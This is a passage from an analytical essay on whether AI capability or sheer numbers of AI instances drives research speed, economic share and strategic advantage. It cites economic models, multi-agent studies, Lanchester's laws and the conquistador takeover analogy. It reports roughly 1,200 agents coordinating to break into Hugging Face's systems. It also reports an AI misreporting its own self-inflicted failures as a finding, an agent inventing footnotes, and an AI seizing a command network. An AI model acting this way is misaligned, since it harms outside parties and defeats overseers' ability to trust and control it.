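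Greater ability isn't enough on its own either. If AI learns to do more tasks but the chips can't run more copies, the same copies have to cover more work. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration sustains itself only if the range of tasks and the amount of work per chip both grow fast enough, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

Tadepalli then estimates how fast both are growing. As with r, progress accelerates only if the returns exceed 1. The returns are about 3.45 from greater ability (range 0.60 to 8.22) and about 1.07 from greater efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that account for this uncertainty, an explosion happens 49% of the time, and efficiency is the tighter limit 80% of the time.

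This result is awkward for both sides, because many weak copies cannot replace a strong one, but AI's range of tasks seems to be growing quickly enough that the amount of work each chip can do may matter more. The result applies only to thinking, because Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. It also depends on how fast efficiency grows, which is poorly known. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

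### A crowd with no organiser

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined what a very large group does when nobody is in charge. The researchers posted questions on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, when it had more than two million agents. They disguised their accounts as ordinary members and did not steer the replies.

The hardest test used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic problems. Of these, 98.4% received no comments. The discussion as a whole reached the right answer on three questions (0.14%). Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%.

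Those percentages mostly reflect questions that received no comments. On the 35 questions that did, the discussions got three right (8.6%), while the two models alone got five (14.3%) and seven (20.0%). These numbers are too small to show much about how well the agents reasoned together. But about three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and many offered praise or expressed interest without attempting the problem. When Li and colleagues removed the explicit answers and showed the remaining comments to nine models, three did better on the questions, five did worse and one did the same.

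An easier test suggests that the agents could combine information but seldom tried. Li and colleagues posted 103 school-level arithmetic problems and put some of the necessary facts in separate comments. Other agents did not reply to 93 of the problems. The remaining 10 received 12 attempted answers, of which 11 were correct. In another test, agents only had to continue a count by posting the next number. They did not respond to 35 of the 50 posts, and only 6 of the 17 replies to the rest were correct.

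Hardly any of the two million agents worked on these problems, because none had the job of answering them. The crowds that played chess against Kasparov and Carlsen, by contrast, had a shared goal and a vote that turned thousands of opinions into one move. The study is good evidence that a large number of accounts doesn't organise itself into a problem-solving group, but it is little evidence of what the same agents could do if a company gave them assignments.

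Agents can also organise themselves without a designer. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident involving roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike the agents on Moltbook, they all had tests to complete, which may have given them more reason to use one another's work.

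### Teams with assigned roles

Companies that use many agents usually give them roles and a way to combine their work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared small teams of this kind with single agents across 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. The single agent and the team had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

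There were four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked independently and a program joined their answers without checking them. In the second, a lead agent gave out the work and reviewed it. In the third, agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a leader with some direct discussion among the agents. The table gives the change in average score relative to a single agent.

| Type of task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
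|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software faults | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

On average across everything tested, using a team of agents instead of one lowered performance by 0.3%, but the effect depends on whether the work can be divided. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. A lead agent then combined their findings. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, one to the inventory and one to making the wall. Only the last agent was necessary, and the messages among the three used computing power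 that could have gone into planning.

Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This could make teams less useful as models improve, at least on today's tasks. But better models let people attempt larger projects, which may be easier to divide than short tests.

Teams and single agents had the same computing budget, so a team of four had to share what one agent would have had. This makes the test fair, but it limits what the study can show about all AI compared with all of humanity. The study tests whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of computing power, while forecasts such as Karnofsky's concern what happens when someone adds far more. A company with spare chips might accept a team that uses ten times the computing power to finish a job twice as fast.

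Adding copies can even make results worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested increasing numbers of agents running on the same model. On reasoning questions, accuracy peaked and then fell sharply as agents were added. Accuracy suffered less on questions that mainly required knowledge. Small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, only got worse. Trammell's formula treats effort above the ceiling as merely wasted, but in these tests the extra agents made the answers worse. A sensible manager could avoid that by switching them off, so the formula may be right about a well-run project but overestimate what a badly run one can do.

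The models in these experiments are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and newer models may coordinate much better. The studies also used short tests with known answers, whereas research can take months and nobody knows in advance which approach will work. The results show that coordination adds overhead, which varies by task, but a team of four is too small to extrapolate to the most that a million able researchers could achieve.

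### Human groups and their tools

Human societies provide evidence on a much larger scale. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich used an influential 2004 model to argue that larger populations can maintain more complicated skills. Most people who copy a skilled person do slightly worse, but a few do better through luck or insight. A large group has more of these exceptions for the next generation to learn from. In a small group, the skill may gradually disappear.

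In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and other marine foraging tools of ten island societies around the time of early contact with Europeans. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and their tools tended to have more parts. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71.

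Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people but only about 5.5 times as many kinds of tools, an exponent of about 0.3. The exponent describes how much a society knew rather than how fast it learned, so it isn't an estimate of λ. But it suggests that a very large difference in population can produce a fairly modest difference in technology.

Ten societies are a small sample, and Hawaii had more than fifteen times the population of the next largest. Population size was clearly not the only influence, since Yap had 43 kinds of tools with fewer than 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 with about 8,000. Contact with other islands may also matter, because people can learn from neighbours who aren't included in their own island's population. Similarly, a count of one company's AI instances would leave out other sources they could learn from, such as published research and rivals'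 products.

In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues put people into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. The players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and could later learn from others in their group. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned, improved their tools more often and were more likely to keep both skills.

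This is better evidence that group size caused the difference, but the largest group had only sixteen people. The game also made it easy for players to see who was doing well and learn from them. Much research doesn't make this easy, because people may not know for years which idea was good. A larger group also makes more attempts, so its best result should be better even if nobody learns from anyone else.

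Krist Vaesen and colleagues dispute the wider theory in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argue that its models link population to culture only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with archaeological and ethnographic evidence. For example, several studies of hunter-gatherers had found no link between the size of a population and the number or complexity of its tools. The risk of running out of food was often a better predictor. Henrich, Kline, Boyd, Derex and others defended the models in a reply the same year.

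The critique weakens the case for a general law that more minds produce better technology. It doesn't overturn the experiment's result, since group size could matter in some conditions and not in others. A small group that hunts in a harsh climate may still need specialised tools, and a large population with plenty of food may have no use for more of them.

Applying this to AI requires care, because larger human groups benefit partly by being less likely to lose skills. AI systems face much less of that risk. A developer can store and copy a model exactly, so a skill would survive even if only one instance had it. Human groups also benefit because their members try different things, which copies of one model may not do. Adding AI systems is therefore likely to help most where developers make the instances differ, or where a large job has many separate parts that don't require different ideas.

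## What each comparison predicts about AI's share of the economy

An economy has many separate jobs, so millions of AI instances could do useful work even if they added little to one another's research. Forecasts of the share of the economy AI will take over still differ widely, partly because people measure that share in at least four ways.

### Four shares

AI's share of tasks is the proportion of the different tasks people used to do for pay that AI now does. Its share of working hours compares the time AI instances spend running with the time people spend working. Its share of income is the fraction of all income that comes from payments for AI's work. Its share of ownership is the fraction of the world's wealth made up of AI systems and their hardware. Software generally cannot legally own property, so people and organisations own that wealth and receive the income from AI's work.

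AI's share of the hours worked at OpenAI may overstate its contribution to research. In September 2026, the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a human researcher worked, according to Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026). AI therefore supplied about 76% of the hours. If an agent's hour had been worth as much as a person's, research would have gone about four times as fast as without agents. But the figure measures hours rather than output, and OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such measures. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, according to the same paper.

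### When people still do some of the tasks

Economists often study automation by treating production as a list of tasks. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and ten tasks, and output requires equal amounts of all ten. At first, ten people work on each task. AI then learns nine of the tasks and does them at almost no cost. The 90 people who did those tasks move to the tenth, which now has ten times as many workers, so output rises tenfold. More AI cannot raise output further, because the tenth task still limits it.

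In this economy, AI does 90% of the tasks. If its instances work at human speed, it also supplies 90% of the hours, because doing nine tasks at ten times the old volume takes 900 instances, alongside 100 people. If the instances work ten times as fast as people, only 90 are needed, and AI's share of hours falls to 47%. People still receive nearly all the income, because AI costs almost nothing and human work is scarce, and each person earns almost ten times as much as before.

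The result for income assumes that competing companies sell AI at close to what it costs to run. A company with a monopoly on the nine tasks could charge far more. If people refused to pay, they could do all ten tasks themselves, but would produce only a tenth as much. The monopolist would have to leave them only slightly more than that tenth, so it could take almost 90% of all income. AI's ability and the number of instances are the same in both cases, which supports the mixed-organisation view's argument that neither determines who gains.

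The tenfold limit also assumes that extra work on one task can never make up for too little of another, which is a σ of 0 in Tadepalli's formula for research. Applied to a whole economy, the same formula gives much higher limits if one task can partly replace another:

| Share of tasks AI does | Largest gain if tasks cannot replace each other (σ = 0) | Largest gain if they partly can (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
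| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

In both columns, people keep nearly all the income as long as AI is almost free and its sellers compete. But the possible gain at 90% differs by a factor of ten between the columns, so any argument that a bottleneck will keep growth slow depends on how strict the bottleneck is.

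The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies a similar model to research. Jones supposes that a third of research spending goes on machines and other equipment, and mostly uses a σ of 0.5, which is about the median estimate across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. If the machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast:

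(2/3)^(−2) = 2.25

If AI did only half of the machines' work, and microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings stayed as they are, the gain would be a factor of 1.44.

The share of people's tasks that AI takes over matters much more. In the model, infinitely capable AI that took over a quarter of human researchers' tasks could speed up progress at most fourfold. If it took over 90%, the limit would be 225 times. A tenfold increase is possible only if AI takes over about half. Jones applies this to Amodei's "country of geniuses" and concludes that even an unlimited number of these geniuses could not speed up progress tenfold if people still had to do more than half of their current research tasks.

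The model also limits how far pay can fall. A laboratory will use a machine for a task only if the machine is cheaper than a person, so people's share of spending is at least their share of tasks. If people do 10% of the tasks, they receive at least 10% of the money and possibly almost all of it.

Jones's estimate of σ comes from comparing research teams made up of different people, which may be a poor guide to what happens when machines improve enormously. The model also keeps wages and the price of machines fixed. That is reasonable for one laboratory, but less so if AI changes the whole economy at once.

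Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, modelled the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, automation speeds up growth gradually. Output is only about 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19% higher in 2060. But in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes infinite within six years. The two models differ mainly in how soon AI takes over the tasks that limit the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti base their pace of automation on the past, so their forecast will be too slow if AI automates tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

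### When AI can do the last tasks

If AI in the ten-task economy also learns the tenth task, no employer has to pay a person more than AI would cost for the same work. Output can then grow with the number of AI instances. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives this as the core argument for explosive growth, since companies can double the number of AI chips in a year but nobody can double the human population that fast. The argument depends on AI being able to fully replace workers.

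The economist Pascual Restrepo studied this case in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). Restrepo assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power, and separates the work that must expand for the economy to keep growing from the work that the economy can grow without. As computing power becomes plentiful, AI takes over all the work that growth requires. People may continue to do some of the other work, perhaps including live performance. Output then grows in line with computing power, and labour's share of income approaches zero. The title refers to the result of a removal test in this economy, since output would barely fall if everyone stopped working.

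People's share of income can be close to zero without their wages being low. Suppose 100 people work alongside AI that does as much as 900 people, and the same work earns the same pay whether people or AI do it. People receive 10% of the income. If the AI grows to do as much as 99,900 people, their share falls to 0.1%, although each person may earn the same as before.

How wages change depends on the price of AI. In Restrepo's model, a person's wage approaches the value of the computing power that could do the same job. If that computing power costs $130,000 a year, an employer might pay a person nearly as much. The price of a given level of AI performance has recently fallen thirteenfold each year. If the price of this computing power fell by as much, the employer would pay at most $10,000. A shortage of chips would keep wages higher, because other customers would also bid for the computing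 power.

Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that if AI and robots can replace all labour, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital, and inequality will keep growing unless governments redistribute. People without savings could no longer catch up by working, and those who save the largest share of their income or earn the highest returns would keep pulling ahead.

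For example, suppose two investors start with equal wealth and both earn 10% a year. One reinvests all of the earnings and the other spends half of them. After fifty years, the first has about 117 times the original amount and the second about 11 times. In today's economy, such differences have less effect because wages make up much of most families' income.

The forecast assumes that governments keep protecting property but do little to redistribute it. Voters who had lost their wages would have a strong reason to demand different policies, so the same level of automation could lead to very different shares of ownership, whether or not wealth still brought power. Trammell and Anson Ho have since written a guide to the main proposals for universal redistribution, *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026).

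### Tests on professional work

In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark meant to measure how well AI does real office work. Its roughly 1,300 tasks cover 44 occupations in nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US output, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). The tasks take an experienced professional about seven hours on average. Experts judged whether the AI's work or a professional's was better, and the best models were already close to parity.

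Within months, GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that AI's effects on the economy remained muted. This contradicts the prediction that mass automation would begin once a model matched professionals on such a test. It doesn't count against Bostrom or Yudkowsky, since on their view AI's share of the economy may stay small until very late.

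One reason for the gap is the kind of task the benchmarks use. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and two similar tests and found their tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. A high score would be useful information, but it wouldn't mean that AI could do all the work of a profession.

The Remote Labor Index, one of the other two, uses 240 complete freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, or an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. When the test came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. This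 is much lower than GDPval's figure, but about six times the best score when the test came out.

How evenly AI improves will affect how long the bottlenecks last. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech had workers judge AI's performance on more than 3,000 tasks from their own jobs. In over 17,000 evaluations, AI performed well and was improving quickly across a wide range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few. If that continues, AI may be able to do the last tasks in a job soon after the others. But the study covered only tasks that can be done in text, which leaves out many of the most likely bottlenecks.

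In February 2026 Ho tested AI on three regular tasks from Epoch AI's own work: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing a newsletter article, and copying a finished article onto two websites. It failed at all three. In the last, an agent copied the text but made up the footnotes. Ho gave AI an even chance of managing the hardest task by about early 2029, but didn't expect to lose the job then. If AI became better at preparing questions for Epoch's podcast, for example, the staff would spend more effort on asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

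In a larger version that followed in October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did less than 65% of the work, because somebody still had to find and correct the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

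In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre to the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor.

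The result is good evidence that benchmark scores are a poor guide to usefulness at work, but weaker evidence about how much of Epoch's work AI could do. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and had begun to automate that step. Removing tasks that AI can do makes a score of zero more likely. The best average also rose from 65% to 82% in about three weeks, which suggests quick progress if the two rounds are comparable. An employer who needs finished work would notice little of this progress until a model met the whole standard, and could then hand over the task at once.

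OpenAI's researchers delegate more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on its coding agents, estimates how often they finish a research task without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Research task | Earlier in 2026 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
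| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs | Not given | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run models for users | Not given | 25% (August to October) |

These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't mean that AI did 46% of OpenAI's research. The company also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so the rise may not reflect improvement alone. If they began giving agents harder tasks, the true improvement could be larger than the rise suggests.

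The report also contains roughly half of a removal test. In a hypothetical survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents, so the researchers evidently think that losing AI would set them back a great deal. The question doesn't cover the other half of the test, which is what would happen if all the people left. The agents would probably get stuck, because people still decide what to work on. Cotra's judgement that AI research had not reached adequacy fits these figures.

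### Investment, revenue and use

Aggregate measures started small and are growing fast. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking made up 1.4% of US output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI. That figure measures what companies spent to be able to run AI, not what AI's work earned, and they could lose much of that money.

Developers' revenue is a better guide to AI's share of the economy. Li and Bye project that it will reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027, assuming fivefold annual growth. That implies about $200 billion a year at the end of 2026, which is less than 0.2% of the world's output of roughly $120 trillion.

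The $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year that Li and Bye calculated for the new hardware would be about 2–4% of the world's output. The figure depends heavily on their assumption that a fifth of the computing power would do paid work at 2026 prices. If two-fifths did, the total would double, and if prices then fell by half, it would return to the original range. The figure is useful as a measure of how much new demand the hardware needs, but not as a revenue forecast.

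The statistics may also miss part of AI's income. Epoch AI estimates that official figures have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Even perfect statistics would measure only what customers pay. If competition made AI ten times cheaper and customers used five times as much, AI would do five times the work for half the income. A forecaster who followed only revenue would think AI's role in the economy was shrinking.

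Surveys measure the share of workers who use AI. In 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults about delegation, and one in five said that AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. The one-in-five figure would be the same whether each of those workers had delegated a single email or most of their job, so AI's share of American working hours or tasks could be well below 20%.

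An advocate of the aggregate comparison can fairly reply that a share doubling every year would grow from 0.2% of the world's output to 20% in less than seven years. But a forecast that extends the trend that far must assume that AI will learn the tasks it now fails at, because otherwise the people who do those tasks would receive a growing share of income.

### How the question changes the date

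In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this an even chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116.

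The date forecast for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. It should not have been later at all, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The word "task" may have made people think of short, separate pieces of work like those in benchmarks. The researchers asked about occupations also had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of obstacles that the other group overlooked.

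A year earlier, the same questions had produced much later dates, 2060 and 2164. Both forecasts are now historical, but the gap between the two questions is still a useful warning because it was far larger than most disagreements between experts who answer the same question. Both questions were about when automation would be possible, so neither date is a forecast of when employers would adopt it.

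In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reach a different milestone, outperforming professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens during the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2047. The assumption makes the dates earlier because it excludes the possibility that AI takes longer or never gets there, but requiring AI to succeed in every such occupation makes them later.

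A much easier definition shows why that word matters. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. Mollick acknowledges that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Both Mollick's assessment and the experts' date of 2050 could therefore be right. However, the panel answered in April and May 2026, before several major new models came out, and might give earlier dates now.

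A forecast date for "most tasks" is best read as a forecast of AI's share of tasks. In the bottleneck models, wages can keep rising after that date. A forecast date for "every occupation" is closer to the point when labour's share of income could collapse, provided the forecast includes physical work.

### Horses and engines

Horses are the best-known case of a large workforce that machines replaced almost completely. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways spread, according to Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). Trains carried more goods over long distances, and horses had to haul them to and from the stations. The number peaked at around 26 million in the 1910s, then fell to about 3 million by 1960.

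Both of the usual comparisons would have predicted this decline much too early. A locomotive could outpull a large team of horses long before 1900. Engines had also overtaken animals in total, with work animals' share of US horsepower falling from about 70% in 1850 to less than 30% by 1900, according to the Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States*. The number of horses still kept rising for decades while engines provided most of the power. It fell only after trucks and tractors could do the remaining work on city streets and in fields.

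The economic historian Gregory Clark described the same change in Britain in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). More than 3 million horses worked there in 1901, but fewer than 2 million did by 1924. Clark wrote that there was always some wage at which all the horses could have stayed employed, but it had become too low to pay for their feed. In Restrepo's terms, having a machine do the same job had come to cost less than keeping a horse alive.

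People differ from horses in ways that could delay or prevent this outcome. Horses could do only a few kinds of work, while people do thousands and can learn more, so machines need far longer to take over every task. Customers may also prefer a human teacher or nurse even if a machine is cheaper, whereas few cared whether a horse or a truck delivered their coal.

The larger difference is in ownership. Horses owned no engines, and the gains from replacing them went to farmers and companies. Roughly a quarter of American cropland had once grown feed for horses, and farmers could now use it to grow food for sale. People who own shares in AI companies would be in the farmers' position. People with only their labour to sell would be closer to the horses' position, but they can vote for a government that would give them part of the proceeds from taxing AI's owners.

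## What each comparison predicts about strategic advantage

Shares and votes protect people only while a government can enforce the law. A company, state or AI system with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore shares and votes. If the ability of the best system decides who gains such an advantage, a small project could defeat the rest of the world. Whoever has the most AI, people and industry will win if totals decide. Writers on AI cite the many contests between quality and numbers in military history to support both predictions.

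### Lanchester's laws

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how quickly two forces destroy each other. Suppose one side has A fighters and the other has B, and that each fighter puts a or b opponents out of action per hour. If everyone can fire at everyone, a side's losses depend on how many opponents are firing at it:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB makes their right-hand sides equal. The difference aA² − bB² therefore stays constant during the battle, and the side with the larger value of quality times the square of its number wins. Number is squared because extra fighters add to their own side's fire and also give the enemy more targets to destroy.

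If the fighters meet in duels, those without an opponent have to wait. Then aA − bB stays constant throughout the fight, and a side's strength is the quality of its fighters times their number.

Suppose 1,000 fighters meet 2,000 of equal quality. The larger side wins under both the square law and duels, but it loses only about 270 fighters under the square law and 1,000 in duels. To tie, the smaller side needs four times the quality under the square law and twice the quality in duels. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out that at exactly four times, both sides shrink towards nothing and neither wins, so the smaller side needs slightly more than that to win. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) describes the same result for the larger side, which under the square law can make up for poor skill with a fairly small increase in numbers. An army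 half as skilled as its opponent needs 41% more soldiers to tie under the square law and twice as many in duels.

Lanchester's linear law is usually used to model ancient combat with swords and spears, and the square law to model modern combat with aimed fire. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) adds that indirect fire, such as shelling an area, also follows a linear law. A larger force can fire more shells, but it also gives the enemy more people to hit, which cancels out part of the benefit of numbers. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) includes a case where the two sides fight differently, with attackers firing into an area and defenders aiming. Defenders who stay hidden can hold out against far larger numbers because most of the attackers' fire hits nobody.

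Fighting can also shift from the square law to the linear law as forces grow very large. In *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019), this happens because a side's fire rises with its numbers while it is small and then levels off. The levelling off resembles Trammell's ceiling on research, except that extra fighters can still replace the ones who fall.

Some contests between AI systems would resemble these cases. Two swarms of drones, each able to strike any drone on the other side, would roughly follow the square law. Two programs competing for control of one computer would be closer to a duel, and so would a negotiation, because a million extra instances cannot all take part. Cyberattacks on many computers fit neither case well. An attacker who finds an unknown flaw can exploit it on every machine that has it, and a defender who fixes the flaw can protect all those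 machines. The result then depends on who finds the flaw first rather than on who runs out of instances.

Lanchester's equations also assume that two isolated forces fight without reinforcements. An AI developer can replace a lost instance from a stored file in minutes, so destroying instances achieves little unless the attacker also destroys chips, power supplies or every copy of the file. But while soldiers are killed or wounded one at a time, a single fault could disable every copy of a model at once.

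Even for human battles, the evidence is mixed. J. H. Engel's 1954 test, one of those cited in *Lanchester combat models*, fitted the square law to the American landing on Iwo Jima in 1945. Engel estimated that each Japanese defender was about five times as effective as each American. The Americans landed about 73,000 troops against 21,500, so each defender would have needed to be roughly twelve times as effective for the two sides to tie. The fit looks excellent, but Engel chose the effectiveness figures to match the battle and had no daily record of Japanese losses. Lucas and Turkes (2004) had daily records for both sides at Kursk and in the Ardennes, and found that neither law fitted particularly well or consistently did better than the other.

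### Measures of national power

Wars depend on much more than individual battles, so political scientists compare whole countries. The best-known measure, the Composite Index of National Capability, averages a country's share of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel. All six are totals, so a country can score highly by being large even if its people are poor and its weapons are old.

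Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that totals such as GDP exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries, which have to use much of what they produce to feed, police and protect their own people. Beckley multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per person, and finds that this predicts the winners of wars and disputes over the past two centuries better than GDP alone or the older Composite Index of National Capability.

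If a country has N people who each produce q, its GDP is qN and its score on Beckley's measure is q²N. The measure squares quality (q), whereas Lanchester's square law squares number (N). The table shows how much better the smaller side has to be to tie.

| Measure of strength | Formula | Quality needed against twice the number | Quality needed against ten times the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | quality × number² | 4 times | 100 times |
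| Linear law, or GDP | quality × number | 2 times | 10 times |
| GDP × GDP per person | quality² × number | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |

A forecaster who applied these formulas to AI could reach opposite conclusions from the same data, depending on which one they used. Suppose developer A runs ten times as many instances as developer B, but each of B's instances is worth five of A's. Developer A wins under the first two formulas and loses under the third.

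Beckley's reason for giving quality more weight applies only partly to AI. AI instances use electricity and chips, so a developer with many inefficient ones may have little output left after paying for them. But the developer can switch off any that cost more than they produce, which no country can do with its people. AI also needs supervision, but not schools, pensions or police in the ordinary sense.

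Carroll and Kenkel (*Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, 2019) tested the older index on militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to wars. They used the capability ratio, one country's score as a share of both countries' combined score, and found it "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcome. A machine-learning score built from the same data did about ten times better. The totals therefore contain useful information, but averaging six of them and comparing the results discards most of it.

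A tenfold improvement in prediction may still leave most outcomes uncertain if the starting point was close to zero. Many disputes end in stalemate, and a weaker country may care more about the issue or have a stronger ally. These results are evidence against forecasting a contest between AI powers from any single total, such as the number of chips or instances. But they give little support to the idea that one exceptional system can win alone, because both Beckley's measure and the machine-learning score still use countries' total resources.

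### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses three conquests to argue that a small force can take over without starting out more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or growing much faster than it. A smaller advantage may be enough if the force can use each success to gain the resources for the next.

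Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in 1532, with an Inca army of perhaps 80,000 camped nearby. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, three of the most important ports in the Indian Ocean trade, between 1507 and 1515.

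Pizarro won by surprising an unprepared escort and seizing the person whom everyone else obeyed. Attrition cannot explain his victory, because he was outnumbered 476 to 1. His soldiers would have needed to be about 227,000 times as effective as their opponents under the square law, or 476 times as effective in duels. An AI system might similarly avoid fighting a country's whole army by taking over its command network, though modern governments have deputies and backup systems to guard against such a loss of command.

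Historians give disease and local allies much more weight than popular accounts do, which credit a few brave adventurers. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall treats epidemics and divisions among the native peoples as the invaders' most important advantages, and steel swords as considerably less important. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac. Before Pizarro arrived in Peru, an epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father, and two of the father's sons had fought a civil war over the throne. The Tlaxcalans and other native enemies of the Aztecs made up perhaps 98% of Cortés's army.

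The sources also make the Spaniards' contribution hard to measure. Gardiner warns in *The Aztec Empire* that the conquistadors' letters and memoirs present their conquest as a just war and belittle the people they fought. Writers who wanted rewards from the Spanish crown also had little reason to give their allies most of the credit.

Kokotajlo said that he was not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail. He had read more history by that June, when he gave the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, and his overall opinion had not changed. Disease was not part of Afonso's success in Asia, so conquests of this kind do not always require it. But Afonso took ports that his ships could supply and defend. He did not conquer a large inland empire, and he failed to take Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea.

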